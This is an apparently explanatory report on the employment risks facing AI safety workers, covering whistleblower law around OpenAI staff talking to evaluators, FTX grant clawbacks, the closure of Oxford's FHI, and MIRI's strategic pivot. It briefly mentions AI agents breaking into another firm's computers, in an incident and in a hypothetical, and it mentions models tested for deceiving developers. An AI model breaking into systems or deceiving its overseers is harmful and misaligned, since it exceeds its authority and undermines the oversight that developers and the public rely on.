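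Neither law lists independent evaluators or journalists as people an employee can report to, so the three OpenAI researchers would struggle to argue that talking to METR was protected. They might have a stronger claim based on what they told OpenAI's executives, but they would have to show that they had reported a breach of the law or a catastrophic danger. Arguing for a better industry policy on model design probably isn't enough. Two OpenAI employees came closer to a protected report when they warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Constantin's account of that warning comes from the House Democrats' letter.

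Section 980 of the labor code generally bars employers from demanding access to an employee's personal accounts and messages. It does allow requests for material that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation, so OpenAI's request to see the Signal chats may well have been lawful.

These protections could also change. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticizes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated, which he says would override most of the main AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. He mainly objects that the bill would make it extremely hard for anyone to stop a company from doing something very dangerous, partly because states could no longer halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It's unclear how such a bill would affect SB 53's protections for employees, but section 1102.5 looks less exposed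 because it is a general employment law.

### How Britain differs

A British employee with enough service can challenge a dismissal simply because it was unfair. The employer must have a fair reason and follow a reasonable procedure, which in a misconduct case normally means telling employees what they are accused of, hearing their response and allowing an appeal. A meeting like the one Korbak describes would probably fail that test.

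Korbak, Balesni and Wang had all joined or rejoined OpenAI in 2025 or later, so none of them would have met Britain's two-year service requirement in October 2026. All three would probably have met the six-month requirement that starts in January 2027.

In Britain, dismissing someone mainly for making a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, even in their first week of work. The disclosure has to be in the public interest and suggest a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or one of a few other wrongs. No minimum number of casualties is required. A dismissed whistleblower can also apply within seven days for a tribunal to order that their pay continue until the full hearing, which it will do only if the claim looks likely to succeed.

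### Severance and promises of silence

US law doesn't generally require severance pay when a company dismisses one person. Companies offer it in return for a signed agreement, in which the person usually gives up the right to sue and may also promise not to criticize the company (a non-disparagement clause). If the person doesn't sign, the company can withhold the severance but not wages already earned.

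Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI and refused to sign its non-disparagement terms risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticize the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI removed them from its exit papers and told former staff it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

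In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley pressed the company on the subject soon afterwards, as Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reported.

Under California law, separation agreements can no longer stop people from disclosing unlawful acts at work. The agreements can still stop someone from calling a company's research priorities reckless if nothing unlawful is involved. Duties of confidentiality also survive a dismissal, whether or not the person signs anything when they leave. Federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but this normally doesn't cover telling an evaluator.

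The 2024 change made it less risky for former employees to speak out, but it didn't give current employees any more protection against dismissal or require OpenAI to tell anyone its reasons for dismissing someone.

### An employee who talks to an authorized evaluator

Suppose a safety engineer's job at a California AI company is to help an outside evaluator investigate an incident in which the company's AI agents broke into another firm's computers. She reasonably believes that the break-in was illegal and that it shows a real danger of a much larger attack. The table gives her likely legal position for several things she might do, and compares it with that of a British engineer in the same job.

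| What she does | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains the logs to the evaluator on the company's approved channel | Not protected | Not protected | Possibly protected |
| Discusses the same logs with the evaluator on a private app | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| Writes to her manager that the company broke the law and could cause a catastrophe | Protected | Protected | Protected |
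| Reports the same to the authorities | Protected | Protected, if she goes to the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected, if she picks the right regulator |
| Tells a journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only under strict conditions |

In the top row, the company told her to have the conversation. That makes it harder to accuse her of breaking a rule, but an at-will employer can dismiss someone who has broken no rule. The entry for British law is "possibly" because the law treats a disclosure to an outsider as one made to the employer if the worker follows a procedure that the employer has authorized. Lawyers could argue about whether an evaluation counts as such a procedure, but using the private app probably doesn't.

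Suppose the company dismisses her a month later and cites the private app. If she has spoken only to the evaluator, she has little basis for a claim in a California court. The one exception is that section 1102.5 also covers an employer who punishes someone because it believes she may go to the government next, but she would need evidence that the company believed this.

If she also wrote to her manager, she has a much better case. The dismissal falls within 90 days of a protected report, so the law presumes retaliation and the company has to give another reason. It will cite her use of the app. If she can show that her report also contributed, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her for using the app alone, which is hard if her colleagues used the same app and kept their jobs. But if the app has deleted her messages, she can't use them to show that she kept the company's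 secrets.

The evaluator's contract with the company won't protect employees who speak openly from dismissal. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms govern what Apollo can publish, so an engineer who spoke frankly to it could still lose her job. Wang has said she worries that employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what is really going on.

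Anthropic's arrangement with METR deals with part of this problem. The company told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. It can still fire an employee at will, but she can find out before talking to METR which subjects are off limits, and the company would have a harder time claiming afterwards that an ordinary answer was a breach of trust.

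## When a donor or grant agency stops paying

Everyone at a grant-funded organization can lose their job because of events at another organization, even if their director wants to keep them. The best-known shock of this kind in AI safety was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major donor to the field within a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had earlier worked on the team that gave away FTX's money. He resigned the day before the exchange filed for bankruptcy.

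### The Future Fund, February to November 2022

The FTX Foundation launched its Future Fund in February 2022. The fund said it made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and AI safety was one of the areas it covered. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022).

The fund worked fast. An open call brought in more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. The fund also gave over 100 outsiders, whom it called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to spend on projects they knew about. It usually approved their choices within 72 hours. By the end of June it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million.

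| Size of grant or investment | Number | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $50,000 | 119 | $2 million |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 102 | $20 million |
| $500,000 or more | 41 | $109 million |

The smallest grants made up 45% of all grants but less than 2% of the money. They averaged about $17,000, which is a few months of one person's living costs. Most people living on personal grants were probably in this group, so the dollar totals are a poor measure of how many people were exposed.

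Fortune put the FTX Future Fund's awards at $160 million by 1 September. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) added more than $50 million promised by regrantors. Both figures are for commitments, which the fund had not necessarily paid.

In early November the news site CoinDesk reported that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, relied heavily on a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. The Future Fund team resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They gave grantees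 an email address and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity.

### Money paid, promised and invested

FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, according to a New York Times count that *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* repeats. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, which left a little over $30 million for the other organizations, an average of roughly $430,000 each.

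FTX's investment in Anthropic was the largest item in the total, but it posed the least threat to jobs because it was a purchase of shares. When FTX failed, Anthropic kept the cash, and FTX's bankruptcy estate (its remaining assets, managed for the people it owed) kept the shares and sold them to other investors in 2024.

Money that FTX had promised but not paid never arrived. The clearest example is from outside AI. Bankman-Fried's family foundation promised the newsroom ProPublica (2022) $5 million over three years for reporting on pandemics and biosecurity. ProPublica had received $1.6 million when FTX collapsed, and the foundation put the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold. ProPublica later returned the $1.6 million. Its leaders told staff they would pay for the team from other sources, which a three-person AI safety group might not have had.

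Grantees who had received all their money were in a better position, but they didn't know whether they could keep it.

### How a clawback works

When a company goes bankrupt, its creditors are paid out of whatever is left. US law therefore lets the bankruptcy estate demand the return of some of the money that left the company before it failed, which is called a clawback. Counsel for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was already a major funder of AI safety, explained the two main legal routes to a clawback in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*.

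The first is a preference claim, which covers payments made in roughly the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. It is meant to stop a failing company from paying favored creditors first. For FTX, the period began in mid-August 2022.

The second, a fraudulent conveyance claim, reaches back two years, which covered the Future Fund's whole existence. The estate can win by showing that the company moved the money to cheat its creditors. It can also win without proving bad intent if the company was insolvent at the time and got much less than the money's worth in return. Donors rarely get anything of equal value back for charitable grants, so even an honest and careful grantee can have to repay on this second ground.

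A nonprofit may have to repay a grant even if it has already spent the money. Suppose a nonprofit received $300,000 from FTX and spent it on three researchers' salaries. FTX's bankruptcy estate would have trouble recovering the money from the researchers, because they earned their pay and had no reason to suspect fraud. But the nonprofit gave FTX nothing of equal value, so the estate can still demand $300,000 from it. The nonprofit would have to repay this from money that other donors gave for next year's work, and next year's staff could lose their jobs as a result.

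A researcher living on a personal grant has no nonprofit to cover the claim, so the estate could seek repayment directly from her, even for money she had spent on rent.

The FTX estate had two years from its bankruptcy filing to sue grantees. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that a grantee was probably safe after November 2024 unless the estate had already sued or the grantee had signed an agreement extending the deadline. A letter demanding the money did not extend the deadline. One grantee replied that he would not be certain until a six-year limit under New Zealand law had passed, though he doubted that FTX's lawyers would bother with a grant as small as his. Another kept the money until the deadline passed, then donated all of it to charity.

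### What grantees returned

The court appointed an examiner, Robert Cleary, to review the investigations into FTX. In *FTX Examiners Initial Report Filed with Delaware Bankruptcy Court May 23 2024* (2024), Cleary wrote that the estate's lawyers had contacted over 300 nonprofits, which together had received more than $200 million. By then the lawyers had collected about $70 million from just over 50 of them without suing. They sought the largest donations first and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost of recovering.

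*FTX Examiner Report*, a post that draws on the work of Open Philanthropy's legal team, noted that many people and groups with grants below $50,000 had received demand letters. Its author was not sure what cutoff the lawyers sending the letters had used. Someone with a $20,000 grant might have had to spend much of that amount on a lawyer to find out whether she owed it.

Of the organizations discussed here, Effective Ventures repaid the most. It consisted of two charities, one British and one American, that hosted projects including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* says the two charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022. The money came from what FTX had given or from donors who had agreed to that use, so new donations did not go to the settlement.

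Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, later questioned that account in *habryka's Quick takes*. He pointed out that Britain's charity regulator had reported a repayment of only $4,246,503, which seemed to him to contradict Effective Ventures' larger figure. The two figures are consistent if the regulator was describing only the British charity. The American charity had received about $22.54 million from FTX in 2022, and adding that to the regulator's figure gives Effective Ventures' total.

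After the settlement, Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into separate legal entities, which it expected to take one to two years. This meant a new legal employer for the projects' staff, though their work continued. Effective Ventures said that events had made the downsides of centralization more obvious. Because a host organization holds the money for all its projects, a claim over some projects' FTX grants could have taken money from projects that received none.

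The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that works on making AI systems follow human intentions, had an easier time. Its *Funding from FTX* (2022) says that it had not spent most of the $1.25 million it had received and that other supporters were willing to fill the gap. ARC set the money aside because it thought the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers and creditors. By 2024 it had returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs. It acknowledged that the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants on work they would not otherwise have done.

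In October 2023 the FTX estate asked the court for a subpoena against the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022 and that the estate wanted records of the payments and any contracts. The request didn't establish that the center owed the money, and it is unclear whether the center repaid any.

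Lightcone was in the position ARC had worried about. It had spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts, partly for a renovation, before the exchange failed. It ran out of cash by early 2023 and stayed in debt until about the third quarter. It asked its two biggest funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the other fund's grant barely covered Lightcone's needs.

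In May 2024 the FTX estate sued Lightcone and a closely linked Berkeley nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality. The estate wanted roughly $5 million back, according to *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations* (Lever, 2024). The docket lists the case as one to recover a fraudulent transfer (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality*, 2024), a label that doesn't mean the nonprofits had committed fraud.

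More suits came just before the deadline. White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, counted over thirty in a few days of November 2024, including several against nonprofits and political committees. A grantee that had heard nothing for almost two years could still be sued in the last week.

### Staff, students and emergency money

It's hard to say how many people lost a job, because no employer had to report it. A student whose promised grant fell through might have gone back to studying or taken a software job, and neither would have appeared in the news. The size of the grants suggests that many of those affected were individuals or very small groups, for whom a delay of a few months could be as bad as a refusal.

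Three existing funders offered some help. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, pointed applicants to its faster grants. Nonlinear, a small group that supports AI safety projects, offered emergency grants of under $10,000 to people who needed money to get through the next few months.

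The FTX estate sued Nonlinear's parent charity for $571,000 on 8 November 2024, according to OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Spartz Philanthropies* (2024). The charity had received money from FTX, so Nonlinear, one of the groups offering emergency help, was exposed to the same collapse.

ARC found replacement funding quickly. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists a $1.25 million grant in November 2022, the same sum ARC was setting aside. The match may be a coincidence, since Open Philanthropy described the grant as two years of general support following an earlier grant in March. An established group with a well-known founder was likely to find a new donor sooner than a student would.

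### Runway when some of the cash may not be yours

Suppose that a nonprofit has $1.2 million and costs of $100,000 a month, a runway of 12 months, and that 40% of the cash came from a donor that has just gone bankrupt. If the nonprofit sets aside that $480,000, it has $720,000 to spend:

$$\frac{\$1{,}200{,}000 - \$480{,}000}{\$100{,}000 \text{ per month}} = 7.2 \text{ months}$$

The nonprofit loses almost five months of runway on the day it sets the money aside, even if the estate never claims it. To get back to 12 months, it would have to cut its costs to $60,000 a month. Salaries are most of the budget at a small research group, so a team of ten might have to lose four people.

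The director could spend the money and hope no demand comes. After eight months the nonprofit would have $400,000 left, and a demand for $480,000 would then bankrupt it. FTX's grantees faced the risk of a suit for two years, twice this nonprofit's full runway.

Averages don't help much when a nonprofit might have to repay money. If a lawyer puts the chance of repayment at 25%, the expected loss is $120,000 and the average runway is 10.8 months, but the nonprofit will have 7.2 months if it has to repay and 12 if it doesn't. A job candidate learns more from asking how many months of money the organization is certain to keep than from asking how much is in the bank.

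Pledges raise a similar problem. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reported in August 2026 that Sampura Research, a new AI safety nonprofit, had raised $6.5 million and had pledges for another $4.2 million. If it spent $300,000 a month, its money would last about 22 months without the pledges and 36 with them. Nothing suggests that Sampura's donors will default, but an employee with a three-year plan would depend on the pledges for the third year.

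### Depending on one large funder

FTX's collapse made the rest of the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them, twice what the Future Fund had put into AI by June 2022.

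Having a single funder is dangerous even if that funder is reliable. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of stopping its support in any year, independently of the others. A nonprofit with one funder has a 10% chance of losing all its income that year. A nonprofit with five equal funders has a 41% chance of losing at least one, but less than a 1% chance of losing three or more in the same year. Its staff will face budget shortfalls more often, but the nonprofit is much less likely to close.

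Having several funders protects a group only if the funders are independent. The Future Fund's regrantors made separate decisions, but all their money came from FTX, so a grantee might have mistaken two of them for two separate sources of support. The fund also gave money to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, to distribute. A group with grants from two regrantors and Longview could have been relying on FTX for all three.

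An organization that tries to depend less on one donor can also end up with a worse one. In a comment under the letter from Beckstead and colleagues, Habryka explained that he had preferred FTX's money partly because it left more of Open Philanthropy's for others and partly because he expected it to give Lightcone more freedom. He accepted it although he had been warning people that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty. For a property purchase, Lightcone borrowed from a different funder because he did not want a long financial relationship with FTX.

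Dependence may also make people reluctant to criticize a funder. A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, wrote under the same letter that Open Philanthropy was by far MIRI's largest funder ever. MIRI had publicly criticized Open Philanthropy many times, and the commenter did not think this had reduced MIRI's chances of getting more money. This is some evidence against the worry, though a well-known institute can probably criticize a funder at less risk than someone applying for a first grant.

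Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of about $1.04 million in January 2025 to ARENA, a program that teaches the engineering skills for alignment research, only six months after another grant. Nothing went wrong in this case, but staff funded by separate grants have to wait for a new decision each time, even when the funder is supportive.

Some of the newer funding comes from governments and AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, with backers that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. These donors make the field less dependent on one family's fortune. They are less useful to a group whose job is to criticize AI companies or governments, because it may not want their money or may not be offered any.

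### A closure and a narrow escape in 2025

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for laws on catastrophic AI risks, closed in 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in May that the field's usual donors had turned it down and that it would have to shut within 30 days unless it found money. The cause was the donors' decision, not a donor's collapse or a court demand for repayment, and the center was too small to continue without their support.

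This happened while Open Philanthropy was offering tens of millions of dollars for technical research. More money in the field doesn't protect an organization if the main funders don't want to fund its kind of work. The growth elsewhere wouldn't have helped a lobbyist at the center much either, because she couldn't easily have moved to one of the technical projects.

Apart Research, which runs short research competitions and helps newcomers turn their results into papers, also appealed for money in the summer of 2025. It was still running events the following year. It could attract small donations from the many people who had taken part in its work, an advantage that a lobbying group with a handful of contacts in Congress lacks.

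### US federal research grants

University researchers also have to worry about the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science research. Starting in April 2025, it canceled well over a thousand grants, saying they no longer matched its priorities. It mainly targeted grants on diversity and misinformation. Most technical alignment research has little to do with either, but work on AI-generated falsehoods or bias in AI systems was at greater risk. Researchers disagree about how much of that work belongs to AI safety.

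Researchers can also lose funding for reasons unrelated to their subject. In late July 2025, the NSF suspended about 300 grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, during a dispute over the government's claims of antisemitism on campus. A federal judge ordered the agency to restore them in August. An AI safety group there could have lost its grant for two weeks even if it had changed its whole research plan to suit the agency.

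Losing a federal grant usually does less immediate damage than a clawback. The university normally spends the money first and then claims it from the agency, so a cancellation stops future payments but rarely forces anyone to return salaries already paid. The university can also keep paying a doctoral student from another budget or by giving her teaching work, though teaching leaves her less time for research.

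The protection lasts only as long as the university chooses to provide it. Even willing donors can't help a group that the university bars from raising money, as happened at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

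## When a research institute closes or changes course

Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024 with much of its largest grant unspent, after losing the university's support. Two months later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it was parting with a team of researchers who had lost the support of its leaders, although it had about two years of money in reserve.

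### An institute with money it could not use

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with enough funding for three years. It studied threats to humanity's survival, and AI became its main subject around 2011. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy hosted the institute.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures promised FHI up to £13.3 million, the largest donation in the Faculty's history. According to the Oxford Martin School (2018), which had paid for FHI's early work, the donors committed £6 million up front and set aside the rest for recruiting staff. FHI could therefore use more than half of the money only if it could hire.

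FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 the Faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money. Anders Sandberg, who had worked at FHI since 2006, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He blames the Faculty's limited capacity to process hires, and then the freeze, for leaving a large part of the grant unspent, and he describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In one case, FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

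These delays also kept FHI from taking on new work. FHI researcher Jan Kulveit ran a COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave and wanted to extend it worldwide. A donor offered to pay, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers. The expansion never happened, according to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough, 2024).

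### How a hiring freeze empties an institute

FHI gave most new researchers contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that firing people at Oxford was practically impossible, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who didn't fit. He estimates that it offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. Once FHI could no longer hire replacements, every contract that ended without an extension reduced its staff.

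Suppose an institute has 40 staff on three-year contracts, a third of which end each year. If it renews 30% of the expiring contracts and can't hire anyone new, it loses about nine people a year. The table compares this with an institute that can't renew any contracts, and with one that has permanent staff, 10% of whom leave each year.

| Staff under a hiring freeze | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
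| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-year contracts, 30% renewed | 40 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Three-year contracts, none renewed | 40 | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| Permanent contracts, 10% leave each year | 40 | 36 | 32 | 29 |

In all three cases the institute shrinks without anyone losing a job mid-contract. Each non-renewal is legally a dismissal, but the public sees only staff moving on. A real institute would probably shrink faster than in the first row, because people whose contracts are about to end start looking for other work.

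FHI itself declined less steadily. The Faculty sometimes allowed a hire after negotiation, and FHI's largest team left in 2021 to become independent. By June 2022, FHI had only as many staff as in 2017. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs there, left that month after sometimes working 22-hour days. The Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours, so FHI had even less help with the paperwork that was holding it back.

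In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, so FHI could no longer wait out the freeze.

### Oxford's explanation and FHI's mistakes

Oxford has said very little in public. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it repeated an earlier statement that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It acknowledged FHI's important contribution to the field and said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work. Several former staff told Ough that relations had worsened after Chris Timpson became Faculty chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment.

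Bostrom says Oxford told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and the university has not contradicted him. Most of the other evidence comes from FHI's side. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and Ough relied heavily on former staff.

Sandberg agrees with the Faculty that it had limited capacity to handle FHI's hiring. By then FHI was larger than the Faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, so the Faculty plausibly struggled to administer it. The two sides disagree about whether the Faculty was unable or unwilling to run FHI. FHI's senior staff discussed moving it to the Faculty of Physics, which would have relieved the philosophers of the work. The move never happened, and FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging it. If they were right, lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation, but Ough reports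 only their suspicion.

A racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public in January 2023. It can't explain the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier, but some people blamed it for the closure. Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, then told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. But the suspension left FHI without a director for months when it badly needed one. Bostrom was not allowed to contact his colleagues, and the university refused to discuss FHI's future with them because that was a matter for the director.

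FHI also made the relationship worse. In a chapter on FHI's failures, Sandberg writes that the institute invested too little in university politics, seriously misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff traveled without risk assessments, and the Faculty once had to keep paying for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel.

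Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he criticized Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the Faculty against Cotton-Barratt's wishes, and Bostrom told Ough that this set FHI back administratively by about a year.

FHI's donors could not repair its relationship with Oxford either. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy asked the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but FHI staff said this was poorly received.

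The same Faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute, another young group working on big questions about the future, which was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024. Its research looked more like ordinary academic philosophy than FHI's did. A single example is weak evidence, but it suggests that the Faculty did not object to every institute of this kind, and that FHI's size, methods and manners made a difference.

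### Where FHI's staff and projects went

The team that left in 2021 had started in 2017 as FHI's Governance of AI Program. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions. It became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI, where its staff kept working with the same colleagues on the same subject. The new organization could also keep hiring, while FHI could not.

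The people who stayed at the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed mostly went to different organizations. Toby Ord stayed at Oxford, moving to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. In its closing statement, the institute pointed out that AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits now work on topics that had once barely survived in a single philosophy department.

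These were well-known researchers with plenty of contacts. Sandberg says that FHI lost many of its junior researchers in particular because of the freeze, and that they have since done great things. He was more likely to hear about those who had done well, so his account may overstate how well junior staff fared.

FHI's leaders had considered making the whole institute independent or moving it into one of Oxford's colleges, but its staff were reluctant to give up their connection with the university. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. If he had, FHI could have negotiated its departure while it still had around 40 people and a large unspent grant, although it might have had to leave some of the money behind.

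Even after the decision in late 2023, some staff did not know when FHI would close. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned in March 2024 that it was closing, when a university IT worker came to his desk and told him he would have to return his computer.

### Why MIRI turned away from technical research

MIRI is an independent nonprofit, so no faculty can freeze its hiring. Its leaders can still end a job by making a strategic pivot, which means replacing the organization's main line of work. They had done this several times before, as Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, recounts:

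| Period | Main focus |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible |
| From about 2003 | Making such AI safe |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with human survival and better reasoning |
| From 2013 | Agent Foundations, a theoretical approach to AI safety |
| 2017 to 2020 | Alignment research with much more engineering |
| Since 2023 | Policy and public communication |

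In December 2020 Nate Soares, then running MIRI, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

Malo Bourgon, who succeeded Soares as chief executive in 2023, gave two reasons why MIRI chose policy and communication. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that researchers anywhere would learn to control smarter-than-human AI before companies built it, and they expected such AI to cause human extinction. They had also become more hopeful about governments, because the public and politicians took the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than MIRI had expected. Bourgon was invited to a US Senate forum whose host opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. MIRI therefore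 set out to win support for an international agreement to halt progress toward such AI. Bourgon thought this plan was very unlikely to work, but more likely to work than any other he knew of.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's update. She accepted a short-term push on policy, but argued that MIRI's real advantage over other groups was research and that it should hire more people to do experiments. She thought regulators and AI companies needed better technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments.

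One reader replied to Bourgon that the failures so far proved little. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the alignment problem, many of them with the same basic assumptions, and thought a new idea from someone with different assumptions might bring progress quickly. Whether MIRI should have kept its researchers depends largely on why progress has been slow for 20 years. Paying for more theory is a poor use of money if the problem is too hard to solve in the time left, but MIRI was giving up too early if progress has been slow only because few people have tried.

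### The end of the Agent Foundations team

MIRI's Agent Foundations team studied questions such as when an AI system that can rewrite itself would keep the properties that make it safe. The team's approach stopped being MIRI's main focus in 2017, but MIRI kept employing the team for another seven years. In January 2024, Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programs.

In June, MIRI (2024) announced in its newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected its work to produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it legally within MIRI while it raised its own money, but decided to part with it.

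MIRI described this as "parting ways". About a month later, one of the researchers wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The researcher was out of work and had not yet found funding. The researcher had spent much of the first half of the year on MIRI's decision process, and then on grant and job applications. Colleagues inside and outside MIRI advised continuing with roughly the same research, so the researcher asked the public for monthly donations to pay for it.

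Readers discussed the future of MIRI's Agent Foundations team in the LessWrong comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024). One asked why MIRI, which wanted a halt to AI development, would not sponsor the kind of research that a halt was supposed to allow time for. A MIRI representative answered that the institute's leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, though they were glad the work existed and still sponsored some other alignment research.

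A supporter of the team had drafted an open letter against the split, but after talking to its members decided they would be better off with their own organization and helped them look for one. A new group called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several of them but received relatively little, so the researchers had to apply separately.

MIRI's June announcement praised the team, and a MIRI employee later wrote in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that the team had been a "slam dunk at the time". Good results do little to protect a team when an institute's leaders think that even excellent work of that kind will come too late.

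MIRI was hiring for other jobs in the same months. Stewart (2024) reported in *April 2024 Newsletter* that it was expanding its communications staff and starting a team on the technical side of AI regulation. The team had two members and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. A mathematician who had spent years on theories of self-modifying AI would not necessarily be suited to either kind of work.

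An earlier round of cuts at MIRI attracted less attention. Its spending fell by about 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022. This retreat from the 2017 research program may have ended more jobs than the 2024 split.

### MIRI's money after the change

In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. Much of that money came from large donations in 2020 and 2021, before the pivot. Those donations let MIRI change its strategy without first finding new supporters, but they did not save the Agent Foundations team. Large reserves protect an organization, but individual jobs still depend on how its leaders decide to spend the money.

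MIRI did not know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for communication and policy. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, the year Soares and Yudkowsky published their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By December it had around seven full-time communications staff and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. It was also doing a small amount of alignment research.

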